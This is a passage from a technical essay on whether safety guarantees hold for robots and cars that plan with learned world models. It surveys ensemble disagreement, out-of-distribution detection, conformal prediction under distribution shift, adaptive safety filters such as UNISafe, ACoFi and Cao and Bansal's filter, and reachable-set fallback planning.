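where $P_N x$ is the part of $x$ that lies in directions absent from the data, and $\alpha$ is the standard deviation of the starting weights. If the true weights come from a distribution with standard deviation $\tau$, the correct variance is $\tau^2\|P_N x\|^2$. Doubling $\alpha$ therefore quadruples the disagreement, although nobody has learned or forgotten anything about wet roads.

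Both variances contain the factor $\|P_N x\|^2$, so in this model the disagreement still ranks cases correctly, and an engineer could correct the scale by choosing a suitable alarm threshold. But a worst-case score has no threshold to adjust, and if $\alpha$ is small, the lowest score is barely below the average even in the strangest scene. Deep networks fall somewhere between Young's two cases, so experiments must determine how well their disagreement tracks their errors.

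### Where disagreement ranks errors well

Vakalis (2026), in *The Intervention Gap in Latent World Models*, tested five separately trained predictors that share one fixed image encoder. Each predicted what a simulated running robot's camera would show after a series of actions. Vakalis measured how well disagreement among the predictors ranked their errors, using a rank correlation that is 1 when two rankings match perfectly and about 0 when they are unrelated. The correlation was 0.678 for situations and actions typical of a robot doing its task, but 0.027 for random ones, with a 95 percent interval from −0.029 to 0.080. The low figure matters because a planner that searches widely considers many actions unlike those in its data.

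However, disagreement did well with two other kinds of world model, each trained three times. Across situations and actions of varying familiarity, its correlation with error was 0.776 for one kind and 0.417 for the other. For distance from the training data, another possible warning signal, the correlations were only 0.521 and 0.140. Combining the two signals by a rule fixed in advance gave slightly worse results than disagreement alone. Vakalis recommends disagreement as the default signal when engineers move to a new model.

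The five-predictor test measured error in the encoder's numbers, which a model can predict well while still getting the positions of objects wrong. *Nothing to Disagree About* (Khan and Šiljak, 2026) measured physical error instead. In its simulated task, a disc pushes a T-shaped block across a floor, and an ensemble of three networks predicts the result. For predictions one step ahead, under the conditions of the training data, disagreement between the networks had a rank correlation of 0.56 with the error in the block's predicted position. Part of this correlation arises because fast-moving blocks are harder to predict, but it was still 0.41 with the amount of movement held fixed.

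### Imagined futures that drift back to familiar ground

A planner has to look more than one step ahead, and it does so by feeding the model's predictions back into the model. In Khan and Šiljak's task, the correlation between disagreement and error fell to 0.22 by the fifteenth predicted step.

In *Biased Dreams*, Berger, Frauenknecht and colleagues (2026) found a possible reason why learned models can agree when they are wrong. When a widely used type of world model started from an unfamiliar state, its predictions tended to drift towards states that were common in training. The ensemble's members make similar predictions for those states, so disagreement falls even though the real robot would not be in one of them.

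They trained the model five times on each of four simulated control tasks, such as making a one-legged robot hop, and added an ensemble of five predictors. For each training run, they had the model predict 50 steps from each of ten familiar and ten unfamiliar starting states, then carried out the same actions in the simulator and compared the predicted positions of the robot's body with the simulated ones. The error grew after both familiar and unfamiliar starts. The predictors' disagreement stayed low after familiar starts, while after unfamiliar starts it began high but quickly fell to the same low level. The model also systematically predicted more reward than the robot received, perhaps because the states common in training were those of a robot doing well.

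Unlike the image-based model it was compared with on one running task, a model that used joint positions and speeds made unstable predictions from an unfamiliar start and showed high disagreement, which would at least warn a planner.

The evidence for the drift comes from two-dimensional plots that Berger and colleagues call qualitative. They also chose the unfamiliar starting states for their high disagreement, so their test cannot measure how often an ensemble fails to flag an unfamiliar state at the start. The drift does not occur in every model. Khan and Šiljak looked for it in theirs and found that disagreement kept rising over 50 steps, even as it became worse at ranking errors. Fresh camera images reduced the error after unfamiliar starts, so frequent replanning should help. But the planner still chooses each action by comparing predicted futures.

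### A changed world that looks the same

Khan and Šiljak then changed the simulated world while the block was moving. They ran each of 200 trials with and without the change, and gave the networks the simulator's actual images at every step so that the change could show up in their input. The table gives the ratio between the two versions. "Surprise" is the difference between the predicted image and the actual one, measured in the encoder's numbers.

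| Change | Physical error | Surprise | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Floor becomes slippery | ×2.79 | ×2.08 | ×0.77 |
| Friction between pusher and block rises | ×1.45 | ×1.30 | ×1.07 |
| Something shoves the block | ×11.2 | ×5.08 | ×1.00 |

On the slippery floor, the networks' errors nearly tripled, but the networks disagreed less. An alarm set to go off in 5 percent of normal trials went off in 2 percent of slippery ones. Two steps after the shove, with the displaced block in full view, disagreement was 26 percent below normal. Disagreement rose most, by 13 percent, when the researchers changed only the lighting, which does not affect how the block moves.

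Given the encoder's output, a small classifier could often tell the slippery floor from the normal one, so the encoder was not the main problem. But the predictors made little use of the block's motion. When Khan and Šiljak replaced the two earlier images with copies of the current one, which removes all visible motion, the one-step error on the slippery floor changed by less than 3 percent.

The training data probably explain this. In those data, friction never varied and the block moved only while the pusher touched it, so the current image and the action were almost enough to predict the next image. All three networks could predict well without using the block's earlier motion. Starting them from more varied random weights would not help, because their disagreement cannot reflect uncertainty about something none of them uses. Khan and Šiljak expect that training with varied friction would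 fix this failure, but the next new environment will differ in some other way.

The study tested an ensemble of three networks on one simulated task. The networks had received about 5 percent of the original model's training, but the fully trained published model also ignored motion.

This problem arises when black ice looks like damp asphalt. Surprise rises in such cases, and Khan and Šiljak note that Cao and Bansal have built a safety method that uses it. But the car can measure surprise only after it has acted.

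### Treating the unfamiliar as a failure

Disagreement can still be useful if no network has to predict the danger. Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025), in *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures*, built a safety filter called UNISafe that counts any sufficiently unfamiliar step as a failure. This resembles Cohen and Hutter's idealised agent, which always considers a world in which the untried action is a disaster, except that UNISafe's designers specified the bad outcome by hand.

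The filter starts from a world model trained on recorded images and actions, and a classifier that recognises known failures such as a falling block. The classifier gives each imagined state $z$ a margin $\ell(z)$, which is negative if the state is a failure. A separate ensemble of five or ten networks predicts the world model's next state, and their disagreement gives the step an uncertainty $u$. UNISafe measures disagreement much as in the formula for $I$ above, but with a different entropy. Subtracting the average entropy of the individual predictions removes the randomness that each network expects anyway. The combined margin is

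$$\tilde\ell(z,u) = \min\{\ell(z),\ \kappa(\epsilon - u)\},$$

where $\epsilon$ is a threshold and $\kappa$ a positive scaling factor. The margin is negative if the state is a known failure or the step leading to it is too unfamiliar.

A state can be safe now but leave no way to avoid a later failure. UNISafe therefore learns a value that, apart from a discount factor, satisfies

$$V(z,u) = \min\{\tilde\ell(z,u),\ \max_a V(z',u')\},$$

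where $z'$ and $u'$ are the state and uncertainty after action $a$. This is the smallest margin the robot will meet from here on if it acts as safely as it can. When another controller proposes an action, the filter predicts the next state. If the value there is too low, the filter substitutes the safest action it has learned.

UNISafe checks the step as well as the predicted state because the state can look normal even when the prediction makes no sense. In one example, a simulated car drove into an area missing from the data, and the world model predicted that it would jump to a safe place elsewhere. Because the formula for $V$ takes a minimum, low disagreement at later steps cannot offset high disagreement at an earlier one. This should protect the filter against the drift that Berger and colleagues describe, provided that disagreement at the first unfamiliar step exceeds the threshold.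 It offers no protection when disagreement is low from the start.

Seo and colleagues set the threshold by conformal prediction, using familiar recordings they had kept out of training. This limits how often the filter flags familiar runs as unfamiliar, but not how many unfamiliar steps it misses.

The simplest test of UNISafe used a simulated car that moves at constant speed and can turn left, turn right or go straight. All 1,000 training runs stayed out of the danger zone, so the training data contained no failures. UNISafe still classified 95 percent of unsafe states and 93 percent of safe states correctly. But raising the threshold by 0.3 cut the share of unsafe states it recognised to 43 percent.

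In a harder simulation, a robot arm had to pull the middle block from a stack of three while leaving the top block resting on the bottom one. The training data consisted of 3,000 runs, some safe and some unsafe. The researchers tested each filter from 1,000 random starting positions, with the same controller proposing the actions.

| Filter | Success | Failure | Ran out of time | Actions replaced |
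|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58% | 41% | 1% | 0% |
| Known failures only | 68% | 30% | 1% | 7% |
| UNISafe | 72% | 20% | 8% | 38% |
| UNISafe with plain variance as the uncertainty | 54% | 18% | 28% | 51% |
| COMBO, a pessimistic learning method | 47% | 41% | 12% | 55% |

UNISafe halved the failures and raised the success rate. Using plain variance, which does not separate lack of knowledge from randomness, led to slightly fewer failures but made the arm run out of time much more often. COMBO, which lowers the estimated value of unfamiliar options without measuring uncertainty explicitly, replaced more than half of the actions without reducing failures. It seems to matter more where a system is cautious than how cautious it is.

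The hardware test used a robot arm and a Jenga tower. The world model learned from 720 runs, including 90 failures. Seo and colleagues then replayed the actions from 50 runs in which the tower had collapsed, and let each filter intervene. The tower collapsed less often with UNISafe than with the filter that accounted only for recorded failures. A person steering the arm could still tilt and pull blocks freely as long as the movements were careful.

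In most of these tests, the system reaches unfamiliar situations through its own actions, so a familiar alternative is usually available. Seo and colleagues assume that the robot starts in a familiar, safe state and encounters no unknown disturbances or visual distractions. A floor that turns slippery is such a disturbance, and the models may not disagree when it happens. Seo and colleagues also say that their filter does not formally guarantee a zero failure rate, partly because the prediction can be wrong even for a step that counts as familiar.

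When even the safest action is too unfamiliar, an extended version of UNISafe halts the robot and requests help. The robot kept working when the target block changed colour, but halted when the camera's view differed greatly from the training images. Halting is reasonable for an arm beside a Jenga tower, but a car on a motorway would need a safe way to stop.

### Is an unfamiliar scene a dangerous one?

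UNISafe treats disagreement as a sign that a step is unfamiliar, and unfamiliarity as a sign of danger. Either inference can fail. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) examines networks that classify images. A network that has learned to tell cats from dogs may confidently call an aeroplane a dog, because it has learned only the features that separate the two animals, and its confidence reflects only which label fits better. Across 14 networks, confidence thresholds that accepted 95 percent of familiar images also accepted, on average, more than 60 percent of images from outside the training categories.

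The networks in an ensemble may not disagree more about unfamiliar inputs than about familiar ones. With unlimited familiar data, a network would have no uncertainty left about its weights, so its epistemic uncertainty would vanish even though it could still encounter kinds of objects it had never seen. Li and colleagues found that an uncertainty-aware classifier became worse at detecting new categories as its training data grew. Aldomà and colleagues trained five networks on small photographs of animals and vehicles, then showed them pictures of house numbers. The networks did not systematically disagree more about the house numbers than about the animals and vehicles. These results apply less directly to world models, which predict a whole next state rather than a label and so have more to disagree about.

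No detector built from familiar data alone can work against every kind of novelty. Suppose a system reduces each scene to one number, familiar scenes follow a bell curve around 0 with a standard deviation of 1, and the engineers accept false alarms on 5 percent of familiar scenes. If unfamiliar scenes centre on 2 with the same spread, the best detector flags every number above 1.64 and catches 64 percent of them. But it catches almost none if they centre on −2. Flagging extreme numbers on both sides catches 52 percent in either case, but none if the unfamiliar scenes cluster tightly around 0.

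Engineers can train a good detector if they know how the new scenes will differ or have representative examples of them. Li and colleagues added an "anything else" category to a classifier, with examples of other objects, but this worked only for new objects that resembled those examples. They cite driving as a field in which each unfamiliar case is different.

*REDOUBT* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) approves a driving plan only if it passes two checks. One estimates how likely the scene is under the training distribution. The other predicts whether the plan will cause a collision or take the vehicle outside the drivable area. The researchers tested REDOUBT with four learned planners in the nuPlan simulator. They treated the more common half of nuPlan's 73 scenario types, which make up 95 percent of the data, as familiar and the rest as out-of-distribution.

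REDOUBT warns particularly about planners that are certain in out-of-distribution (OOD) scenes, such as one that makes an overconfident turn across traffic in a type of scene it was not trained on. Its main results do not measure how common this is. They count a scene as potentially unsafe if it is OOD or if the planner commits a violation in it. REDOUBT caught 90.5 percent of such scenes, and 10.7 percentage points of that came from a group labelled "OOD and certain". In that table, "certain" means that no violation occurred, so those scenes count as potentially unsafe only because they are rare. Another 1.2 points came from familiar scenes in which the planner did commit a violation, which a check for unfamiliarity alone would miss.

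The results for the separate checks are less encouraging. With other road users reacting to the car, a threshold that accepted 95 percent of familiar scenes also accepted 61 percent of the OOD ones, averaged over the four planners. This was still better than all seven rival detectors. Predicting the harm directly was no easier, even though REDOUBT's trained predictor ranked errors better than RIP's variance signal in a separate test on recorded drives. A collision check set to catch 95 percent of the cases in which the car caused a collision also raised an alarm in 58 percent of the cases in which the car did not. A car that braked at every alarm would therefore interrupt more than half of the drives in which it would not have caused a collision.

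## Can calibration on past errors supply the guarantee?

Disagreement between networks is only an indirect sign of error. Engineers can instead measure the size of a model's errors in cases where they know the outcome, and make the planner cautious enough to allow for errors of that size. Conformal prediction does this, and its proof doesn't depend on the model being accurate.

### From past errors to a margin

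Suppose a network predicts where a pedestrian will be in one second. The engineers set aside nine recorded pedestrians that the network did not train on and measure how far each prediction was from the truth. Seven of the errors are at most 0.7 metres, and the other two are 0.9 and 1.5 metres. The engineers want a margin that the next error will exceed with probability at most $\alpha = 0.2$. With $n$ errors, they take the one in position

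$$\lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil,$$

counting from the smallest and rounding up. Here that is the eighth, so the margin is 0.9 metres.

The proof ranks the next pedestrian's error together with the nine old ones. If the ten cases are *exchangeable*, meaning that reordering them doesn't change their joint probability, the new error is equally likely to have any of the ten ranks. With probability 8/10 it is among the eight smallest, and then it cannot exceed 0.9 metres. The argument uses only the ranks of the errors, so it works for any network, though a poor network gets a wider margin.

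Stricter targets require more data. With nine cases and $\alpha = 0.05$, the formula sets the margin at the tenth smallest of nine errors. There is no tenth error, so the margin is infinite. A target of one miss in 1,000 requires at least 999 cases.

### From a margin to a model set

*Safe Planning in Dynamic Environments using Conformal Prediction* (Lindemann, Cleaveland and colleagues, 2022) used such margins as constraints on a planner and demonstrated the method at a crowded intersection in the CARLA simulator. In the pedestrian example, the planner would draw a disc of radius 0.9 metres around the pedestrian's predicted position and accept only plans that avoid the whole disc. This is worst-case planning over a model set with one model for each point in the disc. A worst-case score is a valid bound if the truth lies in the set, which conformal prediction ensures with a probability of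 at least 80 percent.

A drive involves many predictions, and a passenger wants a bound that covers all of them. *Robust Conformal Prediction for Adaptive Motion Planning Among Interactive Agents* (Prashar, 2024) describes a way to get one. Engineers divide each prediction error on a recorded drive by the largest error for the same kind of prediction in a separate set of training drives, then keep only the largest ratio as that drive's score. A margin based on these scores covers every prediction on a new drive at once, but each recorded drive now counts as only one case, so a target of one bad drive in 1,000 requires at least 999 recorded drives.

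*Pixels to Proofs* (Nath, Srinivasan and colleagues, 2026) extends the method to world models that learn from camera images. Its planner, SLS², calibrates margins for the model's one-step errors and computes a "tube" around each plan. The tube contains every state the robot could reach if the errors stay within those margins, allowing for its controller's corrections along the way. The planner accepts a plan only if the whole tube stays within the region that the calibration data cover and passes a learned safety classifier, which has its own calibrated margin. To keep the total probability of a miss over $T$ steps below $\delta$, the planner uses a target of $\delta/T$ for each step. For example, 20 steps with $\delta = 0.1$ would need a target of 0.005 per step, and so at least 199 calibration cases.

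Nath and colleagues prove that the model's internal description of the scene stays inside the tube for the whole plan with probability at least $1-\delta$. The proof assumes that the errors that occur when the robot uses this planner are exchangeable with the calibration errors. It does not cover the link between the internal description and the physical scene, because that link depends on the classifier.

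Nath and colleagues measured physical safety in three simulated tasks, each with 35 combinations of start and goal. SLS² never broke the safety limit when moving a jointed arm or when two arms carried a rope around an obstacle. It broke a height limit in two of the 35 runs in which a gripper carried a cube. A version that kept the constraints but allowed for no prediction error respected the limits in only 31 percent of cube runs and 69 percent of rope runs. The tubes clearly helped, but these tests included no deliberate changes to the world. On real robot arms, they tested only the basic planner, without the safety constraints.

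### Why the proof fails in an unfamiliar scene

Exchangeability can fail even on familiar roads. Because of the optimizer's curse, errors tend to be larger on the plans a planner chooses than in recorded data. Nath and colleagues try to limit this problem by calibrating on varied, randomised runs and keeping the tube in familiar territory. Other drivers' reactions to the car are a further difficulty. Prashar points out that driving datasets mostly show orderly traffic with little interaction, whereas a self-driving car that merges into a lane changes how nearby drivers behave.

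External shift breaks the assumption more severely. Suppose all nine recorded pedestrians were adults on foot, and a child on an electric scooter now approaches the crossing. If the network treats the child as a walker and its prediction is off by four metres, the 0.9-metre margin is far too small to cover the error, and the 80 percent figure does not apply. Recording a million more adults on foot would make the margin more accurate only for pedestrians like them.

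A better calibration method cannot solve this. In the flood example, the past errors are the same whichever lane is missing, so any margin computed from them is also the same. A margin wide enough to cover both possibilities would rule out both lanes.

### A bound on average is not a bound for this scene

Even when exchangeability holds, the guarantee holds only on average over all the scenes the car might meet. Barber, Candès and colleagues (2019), in *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference*, illustrate this with medical forecasts. A doctor's predictions could be right for 95 percent of patients overall but wrong for every patient under 25.

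The same can happen on the road. Suppose 4 percent of scenes are unlit roundabouts, and the margin fails in all of them and in 1 percent of other scenes. The overall failure rate is 4.96 percent, so a 95 percent guarantee holds even though the margin never protects a passenger at an unlit roundabout.

Barber and colleagues restate a proof that, without assumptions about the data, no method can give a useful margin that holds with 95 percent probability in every individual scene. If scenes vary continuously, the car will almost never have met exactly the same scene before, and nothing rules out an abrupt change in behaviour there. A method that guaranteed coverage in every scene would have to give margins of infinite average width almost everywhere.

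Barber and colleagues then tried a weaker requirement, 95 percent coverage within every group that makes up at least a share $\delta$ of all cases. A crude way to meet it is to reduce the overall failure rate to $0.05\,\delta$, because then even a group that contained all the failures would fail at most 5 percent of the time. This means 99.5 percent overall coverage for groups as small as a tenth of all cases, and 99.995 percent for groups as small as one case in 1,000, which needs at least 19,999 calibration cases and usually a very wide margin. They prove that no method can do essentially better if it must cover every possible group.

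Engineers can do better if they choose a limited set of groups in advance, such as scenes that are similar by some fixed measure. Other refinements improve coverage for individual cases in experiments but, according to *Conditional predictive inference with $L^k$-coverage control* (2025), still target only average coverage. None of these methods helps with a type of scene that is missing from the calibration data.

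### Widening the margin for a limited shift

One way to repair the guarantee is to assume that the new conditions differ from the old ones by no more than a stated amount. Cauchois, Gupta and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Validation*, showed how to compute a margin that holds for every distribution within a set distance of the calibration data. Aolaritei, Jordan and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Prediction under Lévy-Prokhorov Distribution Shifts*, give a version with an especially simple formula. They allow every error to grow by up to $\varepsilon$, and also allow a share $\rho$ of cases to have errors of any size. Apart from small corrections for the number of calibration cases, the new margin is

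$$Q(1-\alpha+\rho) + \varepsilon,$$

where $Q(p)$ is the level that a share $p$ of the calibration errors do not exceed.

Suppose that, in a large calibration set, 70 percent of errors are at most 0.7 metres, 80 percent are at most 0.9 metres and 90 percent are at most 1.5 metres. Without a shift, a coverage target of 80 percent gives a margin of 0.9 metres. With a shift of $\rho = 0.1$ and $\varepsilon = 0.2$ metres, the margin becomes $1.5 + 0.2 = 1.7$ metres. If the engineers kept the old margin $m$, its coverage could fall to $F(m-\varepsilon)-\rho$, where $F(x)$ is the share of calibration errors no larger than $x$. In this example, coverage could fall to $F(0.7) - 0.1 = 0.6$, or 60 percent.

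Once $\rho$ reaches $\alpha$, the margin becomes infinite, because the cases with unlimited errors could account for all the allowed failures. When $\varepsilon$ is zero, guaranteed coverage falls by the size of the shift. *Distributionally Robust Predictive Runtime Verification under Spatio-Temporal Logic Specifications* (2025) applies this result to monitoring systems while they run.

The formula's guarantee is still an average over scenes. Suppose 2 percent of scenes in a new city are unlike anything in the calibration data. With a target of 90 percent, the engineers would set $\rho = 0.02$ and use the 92 percent level, and the guarantee would hold for the city as a whole. But among the unusual scenes themselves, that share is 100 percent, and no finite margin is guaranteed to be enough unless someone can put an upper bound on how much the error grows there.

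These limits seem hard to know in advance. Aolaritei and colleagues tested their method on wildlife photographs from cameras in new places, where a network had to choose among 182 classes. They tried many values of $\varepsilon$ and $\rho$ to find which pairs reached 90 percent coverage. The best pair gave about seven candidate classes per photograph, but finding it required the correct answers for the new photographs. In other tests, the researchers had altered the images, so they knew how large the change was. Even then, the value of $\varepsilon$ derived from theory was too loose to be useful, and they chose a smaller one that worked in practice.

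### Generating errors for the new conditions

Rahaman, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *When Environments Shift*, try to make the remaining shift small. They assume that the important changes depend on a quantity the car can observe, such as traffic density or visibility. They train a diffusion model, which turns random noise into realistic samples, to generate the prediction errors typical of each value of that quantity. While driving, the car observes the current value, generates hundreds of matching errors, and computes its margin from them. It then adds an allowance based on $r$, a limit on the difference between the generated errors and the real ones.

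They prove that the car avoids collisions throughout a run with probability at least $1-\delta$, provided that the true difference is at most $r$ and the planner finds an acceptable plan at every step. They say that nobody can know $r$ without prior knowledge. They estimate it from data collected in the new conditions or, if there are none, from the most similar conditions they have data for.

The measurements come from a simple simulated two-lane corridor where the car has to pass two moving obstacles. Rahaman and colleagues made ten altered versions by changing the obstacles' speeds and destinations. They trained the diffusion model on five and kept the other five for testing. Four of the test versions lay between versions used in training, and the fifth lay next to one. With the widened margins, the planner reached its 90 percent target for predictions and had almost no collisions in any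 of the ten versions.

The comparison with ordinary conformal prediction depends on how often the planner replans. When it planned only once, at the start, a margin calibrated on the original conditions led to frequent collisions. When it replanned at every step, it had far fewer collisions, even where prediction errors exceeded the margin more often than intended. Some of the safety therefore came from fresh observations rather than the statistical guarantee.

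This approach can handle a quantity that the designers thought of and varied in training, such as traffic density. It does not cover a printed wall, which is not a change in traffic density. The proof also does not cover changes that the car causes by influencing other drivers, which Rahaman and colleagues leave to future work.

### Correcting the margin after each error

If nobody can limit the shift in advance, the system can adjust as it goes. Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, replace the fixed target $\alpha$ with a working value $\alpha_t$, which changes after every prediction:

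$$\alpha_{t+1} = \alpha_t + \lambda(\alpha - \mathrm{err}_t).$$

Here $\mathrm{err}_t$ is 1 if the latest error exceeded the margin and 0 otherwise, and $\lambda$ sets the speed of adjustment. The next margin is the $1-\alpha_{t+1}$ quantile of past errors. With $\alpha = 0.2$ and $\lambda = 0.05$, each miss lowers the working value by 0.04, which widens the margin, and each success raises it by 0.01.

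The guarantee needs no assumption about the data, so it holds even in an OOD scene. When $\alpha_t$ falls below 0, the margin becomes infinite and the next prediction cannot miss. When it rises above 1, the rule counts the next prediction as a miss. The working value therefore stays between $-\lambda$ and $1+\lambda$. Adding up the updates over $T$ steps shows that its total change equals $\lambda$ times the difference between the expected number of misses, $\alpha T$, and the actual number. If the working value starts at $\alpha$, it follows that

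$$\left|\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\mathrm{err}_t - \alpha\right| \le \frac{\max(\alpha, 1-\alpha)+\lambda}{T\lambda}.$$

With the values above, the right-hand side is $17/T$, which is 0.17 after 100 steps and 0.017 after 1,000. This allows up to 37 misses in the first 100 steps and up to 217 in the first 1,000.

The bound does not restrict when the misses happen. Suppose the working value starts a cycle at 0 and the next 100 predictions all succeed, perhaps because the road is empty and the predictions keep getting better. The working value rises to 1 and the margin shrinks to zero. The next 25 predictions can all miss before the working value returns to 0. This cycle could repeat forever with a miss rate of 20 percent. At 20 decisions a second, the 25 misses last 1.25 seconds, and a car travelling at 30 metres per second covers almost 38 metres in that time. If traffic makes the predictions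 difficult, the misses will tend to come in traffic, when the margin matters most.

Gibbs and Candès tested the method on stock prices, where a cluster of misses matters less than it would in a safety-critical system. Their adaptive margins kept coverage close to the 90 percent target through the 2008 financial crisis, when fixed margins failed badly for some shares. But they measured coverage over windows of 500 trading days, which can hide a short cluster of misses. *Unifying Different Theories of Conformal Prediction* (2025) describes the adaptive guarantee as weaker than the usual one because it applies only to the average over the stream of data.

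### A filter that checks its own predictions

*Safe Control using Learned Safety Filters and Adaptive Conformal Inference* (Huriot, Tabbara and Sibai, 2026) applies the adaptive rule to a safety filter called ACoFi. Like UNISafe, ACoFi switches from the task controller to a learned safe controller when a learned safety value is too low. After each step, it compares the value it predicted with an updated value based on the next observation. If its predictions have been too high, it raises the value required for the task controller to act.

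Huriot and colleagues prove that, in the long run, the filter's lower limit for the next safety value holds in at least a fraction $1-\alpha$ of steps. They call this a "soft safety guarantee rather than a hard safety guarantee". Because both the prediction and the update come from learned models, the theorem limits how often the two are inconsistent, but not how often the car hits something.

In a simulated driving task with runs of 1,000 steps, ACoFi with $\alpha = 0.1$ averaged 20 unsafe steps, compared with 140 under a fixed threshold. Huriot and colleagues counted a step as unsafe when the learned value was too low, so this figure does not directly measure collisions. The extra caution also reduced the average number of goals the car reached per run to 0.80, compared with 1.16 under the fixed threshold and 5.92 with no filter.

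### Searching around the prediction

*When World Models Lie* (Cao and Bansal, 2026) bases its filter on a more direct signal, surprise. This is the world model's prediction error, measured as the distance between its prediction and the next camera image in the encoder's output space. The adaptive rule turns recent errors into a radius $q_t$.

The filter then predicts where the task controller's proposed action would lead and searches for the least safe state within that radius of the prediction. In symbols, it computes

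$$\bar V(\hat z) = \min_{z} V(z) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \|z - \hat z\| \le \min(q_t, q_{\max}),$$

where $\hat z$ is the predicted state and $V$ is a learned safety value. If $\bar V$ is too low, a learned safe controller takes over. When the model has been accurate, the search covers a small region and the filter rarely interferes. After a large error, the region grows and the filter becomes more cautious.

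The cap $q_{\max}$ stops the search from reaching states that make no physical sense. LUCID's adversary could reach such states when it had no such restriction, which made it too powerful. Cao and Bansal set the cap from recorded runs. For each run, they find the level that the error stays below for most steps, then choose a cap high enough to cover that level in most runs. A new run starts with the radius at its cap because the filter has no errors to learn from yet.

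### Where the ensemble stayed confident

Their first test used a simulated car that had to avoid obstacles. The world model learned from 1,500 runs at normal speed. The researchers then added a slippery zone in which the car moved 1.5 times as fast. The disagreement in an ensemble of the kind UNISafe uses was about the same inside the zone as outside it, and stayed below the alarm threshold until the car crashed. ACoFi's signal stayed at zero for several steps after the car entered the zone, because a safety value learned inside a wrong model can be consistent with that model. The prediction error rose sharply as soon as the car sped up, and Cao and Bansal's filter steered the car away in time. The test illustrates individual runs and does not give a collision rate.

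The second test used a simulated robot arm that had to put a globe on a shelf without knocking over a vase. The training data contained 1,714 safe runs and 1,286 failures. In ordinary conditions, the new filter had the fewest failures and a success rate similar to the other methods'. The researchers then disturbed the world model by changing the length of its time steps or by feeding it old images. Under these disturbances, the new filter had the highest success rate and far fewer failures than ACoFi or a filter that did not adapt. UNISafe had even fewer failures, but it often stalled because it treated many states as too unfamiliar.

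### The 480 hardware runs

In a hardware test, a robot arm had to throw a tomato from a dustpan into a bin. Cao and Bansal recorded 120 runs, half successes and half failures, under three conditions: ordinary throws, throws with a sudden jerk, and throws during which the world model received images ten steps old. They replayed each recording with four filters, for 480 runs in total. By intervening, a filter could rescue a failed run or spoil a successful one.

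All four filters prevented many of the ordinary failures. When the arm jerked, UNISafe and the new filter still prevented many failures, but ACoFi and the filter without adaptation prevented few. When the images were old, the best of the other three filters prevented only half as many failures as the new one. The world model then lagged about two thirds of a second behind events, but the ensemble's disagreement stayed low in the run that Cao and Bansal examined in detail.

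These results show that observed errors can reveal problems that disagreement misses. But each comparison of rescues used only 20 recordings per condition, and the arm repeated its recorded movements without reacting to the scene until a filter intervened. A jerk and a delay are also only two of the ways conditions can change.

### What the bound allows

Cao and Bansal prove a bound on how often the true error exceeds the radius of the search. With probability at least $1-\alpha_{\text{cal}}$, the share of such steps is at most

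$$\alpha + \alpha_{\text{traj}} + \frac{\max(\alpha,1-\alpha)+\lambda}{T\lambda},$$

where $\alpha_{\text{traj}}$ and $\alpha_{\text{cal}}$ are the shares of steps and of recorded runs that the cap may leave uncovered. In the simulated arm test, the settings were $\alpha = 0.2$, $\alpha_{\text{traj}} = 0.1$ and $\alpha_{\text{cal}} = 0.05$. However long the run, the bound therefore allows the true state to lie outside the search region in 30 percent of steps, and it can fail altogether in 5 percent of runs. On the real arm, with $\alpha_{\text{traj}}$ and $\alpha_{\text{cal}}$ both at 0.25, these figures were 45 percent of steps and 25 percent of runs.

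The filter performed much better than these numbers guarantee, so the bound does not explain its success. The bound also does not limit failures, because a state inside the search region may still have a wrong safety value. The adaptive rule needs no assumption about the data, but the cap requires new runs to be exchangeable with the recorded ones. Cao and Bansal note that the filter itself can violate this by making recovery movements that the recordings do not contain. They state that their method is reactive and "does not provide formal safety guarantees".

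The filter reacts only after a prediction has gone wrong, which matters more for a car than for a robot arm with a dustpan. In the slippery zone, the simulated car had enough room to turn after its first bad prediction. If the obstacle had been at the edge of the zone, the filter would have had no unusual error to react to until it was too late to avoid a collision.

Even an alarm that comes in time only switches control to a safe controller trained inside the world model that has just proved wrong. Huriot and colleagues state that ACoFi does not certify its safe controller. Steering away happened to work on the slippery patch, but a controller trained only on dry asphalt may respond to black ice by braking hard.

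## Can physical limits and a fallback manoeuvre supply the guarantee?

A controller that learned to brake on dry asphalt may fail on black ice, but some facts hold in any scene. A pedestrian cannot run at 50 metres per second, and a lorry cannot jump sideways. Engineers can plan for the worst case that physics or traffic law permits, without relying on a network to predict what is likely. If the limits are correct, the model set includes the true behaviour even in a scene that nobody has recorded.

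### Where a pedestrian could be

The *reachable set* of a road user contains every state, such as a position and a speed, that they could reach within a given time. If a pedestrian can run at up to 4.5 metres per second in any direction, then after $t$ seconds they must be somewhere in a disc of radius $4.5t$ metres around their starting point.

Now suppose a car is travelling at 10 metres per second, takes 0.3 seconds to react and then brakes at 4 metres per second squared. It covers 3 metres before the brakes act and $10^2/(2 \times 4) = 12.5$ metres afterwards, so it stops after 15.5 metres and 2.8 seconds. By then the disc has a radius of 12.6 metres. If the pedestrian started 3 metres to the side of the car's path, the disc covers the path for

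$$\sqrt{12.6^2 - 3^2} \approx 12.2 \text{ metres}$$

in each direction. Ignoring the size of the car and the person, the car is certain to stop before the two could meet only if the pedestrian starts at least $15.5 + 12.2 = 27.7$ metres ahead.

If the engineers assume a top speed of 1.5 metres per second, a brisk walk, the distance falls to 18.4 metres. Both calculations work without data on what pedestrians usually do, but they need the correct top speed, braking rate and pedestrian position.

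### Keeping a way out at every step

A check on one braking manoeuvre covers only the next few seconds. *Tackling Occlusions & Limited Sensor Range with Set-based Safety Verification* (2018) extends this protection to a whole trip by induction. The car starts in a safe state with a verified fallback, such as braking to a stop. At each step, the planner looks for a new plan whose first part ends at a point where another verified fallback is available. If it finds one, the car drives that first part and stores the new fallback. Otherwise, the car carries out the fallback it stored one step earlier, which avoids every place that other road users could reach.

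This argument supplies the assumption that a safe option remains at each later step, which is one of the five a guarantee needs. The fallback must end in a state where the car can stay safe indefinitely. In *SanDRA* (2025), which applies this kind of check to a large language model's driving decisions, one such state is following the car in front under a cruise controller that engineers have proved correct. The prediction must also cover the time until the car reaches that state. Gentle braking lengthens that time, so the reachable sets grow larger and the planner finds fewer plans that pass the check.

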